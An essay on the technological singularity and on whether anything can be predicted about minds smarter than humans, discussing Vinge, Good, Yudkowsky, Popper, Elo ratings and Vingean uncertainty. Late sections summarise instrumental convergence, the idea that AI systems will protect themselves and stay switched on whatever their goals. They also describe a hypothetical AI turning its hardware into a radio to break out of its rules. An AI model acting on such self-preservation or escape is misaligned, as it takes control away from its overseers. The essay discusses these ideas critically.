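# Prediction and Scientific Progress Beyond a Technological Singularity

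## Three meanings of the technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for existing models of the world. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and the heads of AI companies have recently taken it up. Many predictions about energy, medicine or space travel are calendar forecasts, which tie an advance to a date. The singularity poses a problem for these forecasts because many of their dates are later than the ones some people now give for superhuman AI.

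Suppose an energy analyst forecasts commercial fusion power by 2060, but AI more capable than any human researcher arrives in 2035. Some people would say the forecast no longer holds, because the analyst assumed human physicists, budgets and demand for electricity, which might not matter after 2035. Minds that nobody understands would decide what to pursue, and they might build fusion plants within a year or find no use for them. Others would say only the date is wrong, because AI would face the same physics problems and work through them faster than people could. If it could fit the remaining twenty-five years of work into five, fusion would come in 2040. The computing power used to train and run AI (its "compute", counted in arithmetic operations) also grows exponentially, meaning by a constant factor each year. A quantity that doubles yearly is about a thousand times larger after ten years,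 but it never becomes infinite.

The first answer requires discarding the forecast, while the second requires only changing its date. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave both answers in *Technological Singularity* (1993).

### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a turning point in technology is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, who died in 1957, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on as before. The remark does not mention thinking machines. Vinge later credited von Neumann with the term, but it may have been Ulam's, because he gave this remark in his own words and put von Neumann's previous one in quotation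 marks. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, but Ulam may have intended only a figure of speech.

The British statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a chapter that Vinge and others date to 1965, by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. This argument made the chapter famous, and Vinge quotes it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth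 century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Researchers now call the loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the research that produces the next, better AI. Good's machine outdoes everyone at everything before the loop begins, but a system that writes half the code for its successor is already in a weak form of it. Good also moved quickly from a machine that can design a better one to an explosion, which also depends on how much better the new machine is and how long the design takes.

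In a 2001 interview in the magazine *Locus*, Vinge said he first used "technological singularity" at a panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces that account and a passage from a short article he published in *Omni* in January 1983. In the article, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This worried him partly as a writer, because he thought realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible. A novelist who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In the *Locus* interview, he granted that von Neumann had also foreseen an unknowable situation, but Vinge thought it would come about because technology creates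 something smarter than human beings, and that ordinary progress, however fast, would not be enough to cause it.

Vinge developed this idea into an argument in the 1993 essay, which began as a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, computer interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. The first three depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

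Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had estimated that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe. If so, the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further gains required. There would be a golden age, but also an end of progress. He returned to the possibility in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which he lists in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

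Vinge argues by analogy with evolution that progress would suddenly speed up if superhuman intelligence arrived. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each variation in the world. People can run the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster than people do would gain a similar lead over them, and could speed up the creation of still more intelligent minds. Vinge concluded that developments once expected in "a million years", if ever, would likely happen in the next century. This is an extreme form of the second answer to the fusion question, and it is a prediction about the world after the singularity.

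Yet he also held that people must discard their old models at this point, and he described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". He offered only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, he said more bluntly that he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

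Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity partly reconciles the two positions, though he drew it while arguing that nobody could keep such a machine locked up. By "weak superhumanity" he meant a human-like mind that runs very fast, perhaps a million times faster than its keepers. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in quality, and he doubted that speed alone could produce it. A dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, might never arrive at one human insight. Weakly superhuman physicists would presumably do recognisable physics faster, and fusion would arrive sooner, while strongly superhuman ones might do something else altogether. Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the singularity, but he never said which kind each of his predictions required.

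### Core claims and strong claims

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were conflating several different ideas under one name. He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

He named the first school accelerating change and counted the futurist Ray Kurzweil among its advocates. Its core claim is that people intuitively expect change to be linear, with about as much to come as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. Change is faster now than it was five hundred years ago, and it was faster then than five thousand years ago. The recent past is therefore a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI,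 will arrive. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known version.

The event horizon school is named after the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light returns. Yudkowsky named Vinge as its advocate and judged it the original meaning of "singularity". Its core claim is that humans have been the smartest beings on the planet for the last hundred thousand years, and human brains produced all social and technological progress, so once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past and be weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least that intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, since knowing where it would move requires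 playing at its level.

Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that significantly improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people made smarter by brain-computer interfaces would probably design the next generation of those interfaces. The strong claim is that this loop runs away, like a nuclear chain reaction in which each fission triggers more than one further fission on average. Each improvement in intelligence would trigger more than one further improvement of similar size, though progress would not necessarily follow a smooth exponential. It would then run at the speed of transistors, which are much faster than neurons, and produce minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before reaching physical limits.

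Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support each other. If technology speeds up its own development, machines that improve on human intelligence should arrive sooner than we would expect from linear progress. Because intelligence is the source of all other technology, these machines would add to the acceleration. A world shaped by better minds than ours would very likely be strange. None of these claims requires naming a date or a rate, or giving up on prediction entirely.

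The strong claims do contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a person who predicts technology in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. From 2007, that is forty-six doublings, or a factor of about seventy trillion. This forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim because the forecaster claims to know what superhuman minds will have built. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, since human engineers set the two-year pace and much faster minds would have no reason to keep to it. The strong event-horizon and intelligence-explosion claims contradict each other just as directly, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. Anyone who expects intelligence to surge until it nears physical limits is predicting events in the same period that the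 event-horizon school considers unpredictable.

The three meanings therefore have different implications for the fusion forecast. If technology follows smooth curves, an analyst who read the curve correctly has already allowed for AI's contribution, and the 2060 date stands. If the future after superhuman AI is absolutely unpredictable, no one can give a date. If an intelligence explosion begins in 2035, 2060 is probably decades too late. Yudkowsky was right to write only that the strong claims "tend to" contradict each other, because milder versions can be compatible. Someone might expect research to run several times faster for a while, have no idea which inventions will come first, and still be confident that nothing will travel faster than light. How far such a middle position can hold depends on whether a superior mind makes every kind of prediction impossible, how strongly each improvement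 in AI contributes to the next, and how much scientific progress thinking and compute can produce.

### The word in 2026

In 2026 a number of executives announced that the singularity had begun, mostly without saying which meaning they intended. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that the world had entered it on 1 January. They pointed to a surge in new businesses but conceded in their letter that the term was "fuzzy". Elon Musk had made the same announcement in January and Sam Altman of OpenAI in July, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put humanity only "in the foothills". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, titled his October lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and quoted Vinge in it. But he described AI speeding up science until people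 struggle to keep pace, and he forecast the benefits, which would be hard to do if the singularity were the opaque wall Vinge described. Many of the scientists who object have Good's explosion in mind. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who pointed out that Altman himself expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, tried several definitions, including Good's and the loss of any view into the future, and found that the present meets none of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Shivam also cites, compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where the traveller may be unable to tell when the crossing happens. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim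 we've reached the AI singularity*, argued that the feeling of standing at a critical point is no evidence of being at one, because an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any position on it.

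## The argument that nothing beyond the singularity can be predicted

The event-horizon claim is that nobody can foresee what superhuman minds will do. Anyone who wants to discard the 2060 fusion forecast, rather than just change its date, has to rely on this claim. Vinge's 1993 essay gave it its best-known image, the opaque wall, but little supporting argument. He came closer to explaining his reasons in the notes he posted for three talks in 2005 and 2007.

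### Vinge's premises

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) opens with the most compact version of the argument. Vinge thought it plausible that people would fairly soon create, or become, creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". He called this event the technological singularity and wrote that later events are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He added that this "almost by definition" makes long-term thinking impractical in a singularity future. The argument, with its missing steps filled in, runs as follows.

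1. Technology will fairly soon produce minds that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect.
2. Those minds will decide most of what happens afterwards.
3. What they do will be as unintelligible to present-day humans as opera is to a flatworm.
4. Nobody can predict what they could not understand.
5. So nobody today can predict what will happen after such minds appear, and planning for that period is impractical.

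Vinge did not write down the second and fourth steps, but the argument fails without them. If superhuman minds kept to themselves, the rest of the world would remain about as predictable as before. And a theatre cat that cannot follow an opera can still learn what time it starts, so being unable to understand something is different from being unable to predict it.

Vinge made a weaker claim in his 2005 talks. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he wrote that what comes beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before" (Vinge, 2005). He considered fire, agriculture and the printing press as comparisons, and thought the rise of humankind among the animals was perhaps the closest. In an earlier talk that year, *Hardware Trends and Software Futures* (2005), he used nearly the same words but made the comparison with "previous technological advances". Both statements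 are about degree. Even if the consequences of superhuman AI are far harder to foresee than those of the printing press, some forecasts might still be possible.

Vinge made several predictions about the world after the singularity. In the April 2005 notes, he compared his thoughts on software after the singularity to a tadpole speculating about wetlands management, and said such speculation goes "beyond futurology into fantasy". Yet under the same heading he said it was very likely that plenty of unpleasant jobs would remain for creatures of about human intelligence. In 2007 he wrote that space settlement would probably be important after a singularity too, though "embedded in inconceivabilities". These predictions are compatible with the weaker claim of 2005, but not with the conclusion that nobody can predict anything.

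### The version that is true by definition

Some people define the singularity as the point beyond which prediction fails. The claim that nobody can predict anything beyond the singularity is then true by definition, so it does not establish whether the future contains such a point or whether the arrival of superhuman AI would be one.

Suppose AI that outthinks every physicist arrives in 2035. If the singularity is defined as the point beyond which prediction fails, calling this event a singularity requires showing that forecasts for later years could do no better than guesswork, which is the point in dispute. Vinge instead defined the singularity in 2007 as the arrival of superhuman minds. People could recognise that event when it came, but the failure of prediction would then be a separate claim about the world, and it would need all the premises above. The argument fails if it switches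 definitions halfway through, identifying 2035 as the singularity because superhuman AI arrives that year and then rejecting a forecast for 2060 because nothing beyond "the singularity" is predictable.

Vinge does not quite make this mistake when he writes "almost by definition". He applied the phrase to the inference that if events are unimaginable, planning for them is impractical, which is close to true by definition. His support for the claim that the events are unimaginable was the flatworm comparison, which is only an analogy.

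Vinge was more exact when critics pressed him. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited thirty-four people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, asked what people should say if superintelligence arrived and the future stayed predictable: that no singularity had happened, or that one had and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

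In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and thought it was still very credible. Discarding the fusion forecast altogether would require a "strong version of the unknowability claim", which Vinge also supported, but only as an intuition.

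### Four ways for a forecast to be meaningless

Someone who accepts the strong version of the argument might call any forecast about the time after the singularity meaningless. This could mean that nothing would make the forecast true or false, that its concepts will no longer apply, that no evidence bears on it, or that nobody can use it. Most of these objections apply less to the fusion forecast than to a forecast of US median household income in 2150.

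The fusion forecast has truth conditions. By the end of 2060, either some plant will have sold electricity from fusion or none will, no matter who or what did the work. Not knowing which will happen does not change this, just as a coin under a cup shows heads or tails before anyone looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper similarly held that a theory no observation could refute is unscientific but not necessarily meaningless, because new technology might make it testable later. Testing the fusion forecast only requires waiting until the end of 2060.

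A forecast of median household income in 2150 may depend on concepts that no longer apply by then. To calculate the median, a statistician has to divide the population into households, add up the money each one receives, and find the middle value. Households and money might not exist in 2150. In the email debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge imagined distributed computer systems with parts at least as powerful as a human mind, and saw "weird things being done to the notion of persistent identity". If a person could run as a thousand copies for an afternoon and then merge, the statistician would not know whether to count one household or a thousand, and the median would depend on the choice. Until somebody stipulated a rule, the forecast would be neither true nor false, even to a forecaster who knew everything that would happen in 2150. The same problem can arise without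 AI. An eighteenth-century chemist who forecast how much phlogiston (the substance that burning was supposed to release) his successors would extract from charcoal was relying on a concept that chemists later abandoned.

The fusion forecast mostly avoids this problem because nuclei fuse the same way under any economic system. The word "commercial" presupposes buyers and sellers, but a forecaster could replace it with a physical description, such as a plant that delivers a gigawatt to its users for a year. Median income has no equally simple replacement. Total energy use could still be measured, but it is a different quantity.

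Some of the evidence for the fusion forecast would still hold after superhuman AI arrived. Fusing deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, releases the same energy whoever builds the reactor, so there would remain good reason to think a fusion power plant physically possible. But the past pace of human research would be a poor guide to when one would be built if humans no longer did the research. The evidence for forecasting income in 2150 is weak even without AI, because small differences in long-run growth are hard to foresee and have large effects over that time. Growth of 1 per cent a year from 2026 would multiply income by about 3.4, while growth of 2 per cent would multiply it by nearly 12.

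In 2007 Vinge called long-term thinking "impractical", not false or senseless. But he added that the singularity might not happen, in which case planning beyond the next fifty years could have "great practical importance". He spent the rest of that talk on futures without a singularity, even though he considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. A utility that has to decide now on a power line meant to last forty years can use the fusion forecast, because it still applies to every future in which AI stalls. Fewer decisions depend on income in 2150, but an economist working out how much people should pay today to spare their descendants a warmer climate needs some estimate of how rich those descendants will be.

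### Popper on future knowledge

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming superhuman minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that history develops by its own laws towards a fixed end, which he called historicism and illustrated mainly with Marxism. If this belief were true, social scientists might predict revolutions as astronomers predict eclipses. Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods.

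Most of the dispute is about whether the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. Popper found it intuitively plausible that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anticipating it would mean already knowing it. He also claimed to have a logical proof, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A computer working out today what it will calculate tomorrow would have to do tomorrow's calculation today, so it would already have the result. Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

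Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper made his claim true by definition. He used "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later and do not know now, so nobody can have it now. The argument does not show that there will be any such knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will not know some of the exam answers, because nobody can answer questions they do not know the answers to. The professor's reason is a truism, and every student could still get full marks. The article grants that unforeseen discoveries are likely, because there have been so many. But this is a generalisation from experience, which Popper could not easily have used, since he rejected induction. It also means that some fields and periods may produce more surprises than others.

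Other critics argue that people can foresee an advance in outline. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. And even if nobody can foresee all the important developments in history, people may still be able to foresee some of them. A Marxist could accept Popper's argument and still maintain that the fall of capitalism is foreseeable.

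The television example distinguishes the content of a discovery from its date and effect. Popper's argument rules out knowing in advance exactly which alloy will withstand decades of neutrons inside a fusion reactor, because anyone who knew that would already have solved the problem. But it allows estimates that somebody will solve the problem between 2045 and 2070, or that the solution would make electricity with low carbon emissions. The argument therefore does not apply to the fusion forecast, which is about a date and an effect.

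The argument applies to any period in which people learn something new. Nobody in 1900 could have written down quantum mechanics, and nobody in 2026 can write down what researchers will discover in 2034, the year before our hypothetical AI arrives. If the argument invalidated a forecast for 2060, it would also invalidate one for 2034, so it gives no reason to draw a line at the singularity. The proof about predictors does not depend on a gap in ability either, because it is about a predictor and its own results.

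Popper's distinction between laws and trends is more relevant to superhuman AI. He held that scientific predictions are normally conditional, of the form "if X takes place, Y will take place". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, which no human society is. Forecasters of social change often rely on trends instead, and a trend can reverse when the conditions that produced it change. A forecast date for fusion based on decades of human research extrapolates such a trend, and replacing the researchers with AI would change the conditions behind it. Moore's law is also a trend rather than a law in Popper's sense. In his April 2005 notes, Vinge likewise advises against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and recommends working out several credible scenarios instead.

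This is a good reason to stop trusting the 2060 date if superhuman AI arrives. But someone who understood why fusion research took as long as it did, and which parts of the work AI would change, could still make a better conditional prediction.

### The replies to Vinge

Vinge had found that people usually doubted whether anyone could build a mind equal to a human's, but the thirteen commentators mostly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

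Bostrom pointed out that the strong version implies that people cannot know anything about the world after the singularity, not just that they currently know little. He argued that nobody would then have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate the effects of any present action. Vinge did not accept this consequence. He told Hanson that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death". Ten years later, in an interview in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, but still thought that human choices would affect the outcome, especially if the transition took years. To choose an action for its effects on a period, people must be able to predict something about that period.

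The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned what "unpredictable" means. Before the 1996 American presidential election, the available information justified giving Bill Clinton a very high probability of winning, although nobody could be certain of the result. On this view, a future is predictable to the extent that some outcomes deserve more probability than others. Nielsen thought physics already excluded some outcomes, such as faster-than-light signals. In 1982 two groups of researchers used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future technologies without knowing what the technologies will be. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, so his reply supports the fusion forecast more than the income forecast.

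Vinge conjectured that after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that even superhuman minds could not attain, which counted against the conjecture. But commercial fusion meets both conditions, and no known law of physics forbids it. If the conjecture holds even roughly, fusion power would be attainable after the singularity, though it is unclear whether anyone would still want it.

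### Intellect and knowledge

Vinge had an answer to the objection that every century has brought discoveries nobody foresaw. In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*, a 2012 interview with *Wired*, he imagined a time machine bringing Mark Twain into the twenty-first century. Twain would lack only knowledge, so he could understand our world within a day or two if people explained it to him, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Past inventions had unexpected consequences, but people could make sense of them afterwards. Superhuman minds would put humans in the goldfish's position for the first time. If he is right, the singularity differs in kind from earlier surprises, and the objection that Popper's argument applies to every century does not count against Vinge's.

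Hanson doubted that humans would be in the goldfish's position. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us because it seems incapable of abstract thought, not because it is too far below us on a single scale of intelligence. Humans have general language and several sciences of the mind, so they can reason about minds very different from their own. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, compared superhuman and human minds to a new computer and an old one with less memory. He thought some ideas might be too large for a human to hold, but saw no reason to expect a difference like the one between a computer and a wristwatch.

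Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's point. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. He could fairly easily imagine a superhuman whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's, but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because it correlated vast amounts of information outside its awareness. He saw this as an extension of how people depend on their unconscious abilities. During the email debate, Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

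The comparison with Twain also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the size of the gap in intellect. It concerns explaining the world to someone afterwards, whereas a forecaster needs to know something beforehand. Twain could have understood an explanation of the internet, but that would not have helped him predict it in 1890. Conversely, people predicted eclipses long before they understood gravity. In his posts with colleagues, the programmer Hal Finney gave the example of insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and so sometimes escape capture, while lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. None of them understands human society, but their instincts embody a model of the world that is accurate enough for the aspects of human behaviour that matter to them. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without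 understanding the thinking behind it.

The premise that nobody can predict what they could not understand is therefore false as a general rule. It is much more plausible for predictions that depend on a superhuman mind's reasons, such as which scientific problems it will choose, just as it is for predictions of a stronger chess player's moves. Such reasons would partly determine whether anyone builds fusion plants after 2035, but not whether the plants can work.

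Even Vinge's black-hole metaphor allows for some predictions. He told *Wired* that a few kinds of information about a black hole are still available, and physicists can measure its mass, charge and spin from outside. He also recalled a friend in robotics who accepted everything he said except that the future would be unintelligible. The friend argued that it would be intelligible to people "riding the curve of increasing intelligence". Vinge agreed that people who had enhanced their own minds would understand the world after the singularity. This does not help an analyst in 2026, but someone with an enhanced mind in 2036 could revise the date in the fusion forecast.

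## What can be predicted about a mind more capable than one's own

### Vinge's principle

Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example showed that anyone who could predict all of the computer's moves could play as well as it does, so a weaker player must get some of them wrong. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. This is a better argument for the event-horizon school than Vinge's flatworm, because it follows from what it means to be the weaker player.

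The entry limits the rule to prediction "without machine aid". One reader objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and so get every move right. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its computation. A second computer running the same program could predict the moves in time. The rule therefore limits what people can foresee through their own understanding of the game, but they can still learn a good deal by watching a copy of the system run.

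In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) extends the argument from chess to every decision a superintelligence makes. A person who could accurately predict those decisions could make the same ones, and would then be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

The proof works only against someone who claims to predict all of the decisions. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being able to play as well. Yampolskiy accepts this, since he defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he grants that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. He also cites Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will behave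 in some particular way. The theorem applies to programs regardless of their intelligence, and people can still prove things about particular programs, so it gives no special reason to treat superhuman AI as the point where prediction fails.

### The result of the game

Yampolskiy's proof is about actions, and so is Vinge's principle. Neither prevents a weak player from predicting who will win. Chess players have Elo ratings, which estimate strength from past results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

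E = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. With d = 400, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and with d = 800 it gives 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. (Since draws count as a half, a score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.) The only input is the difference in rating, so the person making the forecast doesn't need to know a single move. As the gap widens, the weaker player finds the moves harder to predict and the result easier. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty: being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions while being confident of the outcome they will bring about.

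The blog post *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025) quotes a story in which a character describes the rating gap between two players as a summary of many small differences in skill, most of which favor the same player. The stronger player may still be worse in some kinds of position. A rating also requires a record of games, which nobody will have for a new kind of mind when it first appears.

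In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what he was predicting when he called Garry Kasparov a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". He was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, because in any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov was better consisted of the probability he gave to final positions in which Kasparov had won.

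He compared this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. He can be this confident without knowing where in the city they started, but he must know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the roads.

### The same forecast for every move

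It is sometimes possible to forecast the result of a chess game without being able to forecast the moves. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which Kasparov is the player, though it works equally well with Deep Blue.

Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you assign a probability to every legal move. Your probabilities are well calibrated if the moves you give a 5 per cent chance occur 5 per cent of the time. You can achieve this without knowing any chess strategy. If there are twenty legal moves, for example, you can give each of them 5 per cent. Now suppose you play against RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast for any given turn is the same for both opponents, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to blunder and lose.

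Suppose you know some chess and forecast Deep Blue's moves, giving a total probability of 3 per cent on each turn to moves that look like terrible blunders to you. RandomBlue, which draws its moves at random from your forecast, has about a 70 per cent chance of playing at least one of them over forty turns (1 - 0.97^40). If your forecast is well calibrated, Deep Blue also plays such moves on about 3 per cent of its turns. But Deep Blue plays one only after calculating that it is better than the alternatives, so you have probably misjudged the position. RandomBlue plays one by chance, so the move is probably as bad as it looks. Seeing such a move should therefore make you more confident that Deep Blue will win, but less confident that RandomBlue will.

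A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that a forecaster who is certain Kasparov would never play some dreadful move should give it a probability of zero, and then RandomBlue would never play it either. This is true, but a weak player can't be that certain, because a few of the moves that look dreadful are brilliant. Another reader imagined drawing the moves from Kasparov's forecasts of his own play. That random player would be very strong, and it would be perfect if Kasparov could solve chess completely. So RandomBlue plays badly because the forecaster doesn't know enough about the positions, and a better forecaster would produce a better RandomBlue.

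The fusion forecast can work the same way. If an analyst knew that AI far more capable than any physicist had begun work on a fusion plant in 2035, the analyst could reasonably expect a working one well before 2060, even without knowing which reactor design would succeed.

### Unknown goals and open rules

That analyst would have to know what the AI was trying to do. In chess, everyone knows what both players want and which moves they can make, but people may not know a superhuman AI's goals or the actions available to it.

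Greater capability makes a forecast more reliable only when the goal is known. If the friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport secretly wanted him to miss his flight, the friend's skill as a driver would make him less likely to arrive on time. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that an AI wants to build fusion plants, a 99 per cent chance that it succeeds if it does, and no chance that anyone else builds one. The probability of fusion power is then about 59 per cent. Making the AI infallible would raise this by less than one percentage point, because almost all the remaining doubt is about what it wants.

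A more capable mind is harder to predict when it can act outside a known set of rules. Within the rules of noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But every game takes place in the real world, where there are far more options than its rules describe. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program might find a way to use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet, and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The entry's other example is someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. This person would understand running river water over the walls, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because it depends on facts that nobody knew yet.

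The house would still get cool. Someone who knew that the builders wanted a cool house and were vastly better engineers could have predicted this without understanding the sketch, but could not have predicted that early refrigerants would damage the ozone layer. Open rules therefore harm forecasts of methods and side effects more than forecasts of whether a known goal will be met.

### Aims that serve almost any goal

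Some predictions may be possible even when a system's goal is unknown. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own abilities, whatever their final goals. Bostrom later developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a machine built to prove theorems and one built to plant forests would both need energy and would both need to stay switched on.

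The same reasoning also lets people infer things about a mind from what it has built. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which people find a huge alien machine containing superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently and that something intelligent designed the machine, without knowing what it was for. Yampolskiy also quotes Bostrom, who predicted in a comment on Vinge's essay that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He could predict this without knowing the superintelligence's final goal, because nearly any large project can use more matter and energy.

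Yampolskiy goes further, calling instrumental goals "universal" and predicting that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them. This is surprisingly confident for a paper on unpredictability, and there are several objections to it.

An aim that is useful for most goals may be useless for a particular one. A system whose only goal is to finish a single calculation and then stop has little reason to protect itself afterwards. Acquiring resources also takes time and may provoke resistance, so an agent surrounded by others of similar strength might do better by trading with them. The argument also applies only to systems that consider actions in the world at large. More hardware would have helped Deep Blue win, but its search covered only chess moves, so it never acted to get any. Finally, "almost any goal" refers to the range of possible goals, and people will build systems with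 only a small and unrepresentative selection of them.

These objections leave a weaker claim, that a system pursuing a large, open-ended goal in the real world will probably seek energy and materials. This partly answers the doubt that anyone would still want fusion power after 2035. It supports a forecast that total energy use will rise, but it is much weaker evidence of demand for fusion, since the system might cover deserts with solar panels instead.

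### Physical limits and chaos

Nielsen replied to Vinge that physics rules out some futures in advance, and a few of these limits are quantitative. Light takes about 4.2 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the star nearest the Sun. If an AI launches a probe there in 2035, the probe cannot arrive before 2039, and nobody on Earth can learn of its arrival before 2043.

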